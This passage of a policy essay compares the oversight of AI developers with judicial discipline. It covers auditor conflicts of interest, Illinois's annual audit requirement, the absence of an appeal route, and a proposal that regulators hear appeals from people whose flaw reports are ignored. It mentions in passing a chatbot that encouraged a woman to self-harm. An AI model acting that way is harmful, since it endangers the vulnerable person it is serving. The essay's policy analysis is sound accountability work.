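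### Where the comparison with judges breaks down

Auditors of AI models are less independent than most of the people who investigate judges. A judge cannot choose the members of a state conduct commission or replace them after a harsh decision, but an AI company can often choose its auditor. Even an unpaid auditor needs the company's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Federal judges who review their colleagues have a similar conflict of loyalty, but they have life tenure, and their jobs do not depend on the accused judge's cooperation.

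From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, with checks for conflicts of interest and publication of the auditor's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require audits. The conflict checks should catch an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Having a public body assign the auditors would remove much of that pressure.

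The most important difference between AI laboratories and courts is that laboratories have no equivalent of a court of appeal. When a judge signs an order with invented citations, a commission can deal with the judge in private while a higher court reviews the order in public. The Georgia Supreme Court was able to throw out the faulty order in Hannah Payne's case, whatever happened to the judge who had signed it. Private discipline does less damage when the people affected can also appeal.

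The woman whose chatbot encouraged self-harm cannot appeal to a body that must hear her case and can order a correction. According to Latham & Watkins, European authorities may be able to restrict or withdraw an AI system and publicise their actions, but she cannot make them take up her complaint. She could sue the company, but a lawsuit takes years and often ends in a confidential settlement, which would leave other users uninformed.

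Confidentiality therefore does more harm at an AI company than at a court, and a finder whose private notice fails has a stronger reason to publish. A regulator could reduce this difference by letting finders appeal when a company rejects or ignores a report. The regulator would have to decide each appeal within a time limit and publish its reasons, with any dangerous details removed. California already has a portal that could receive such appeals, but SB 53 does not require its officials to read what the public sends.
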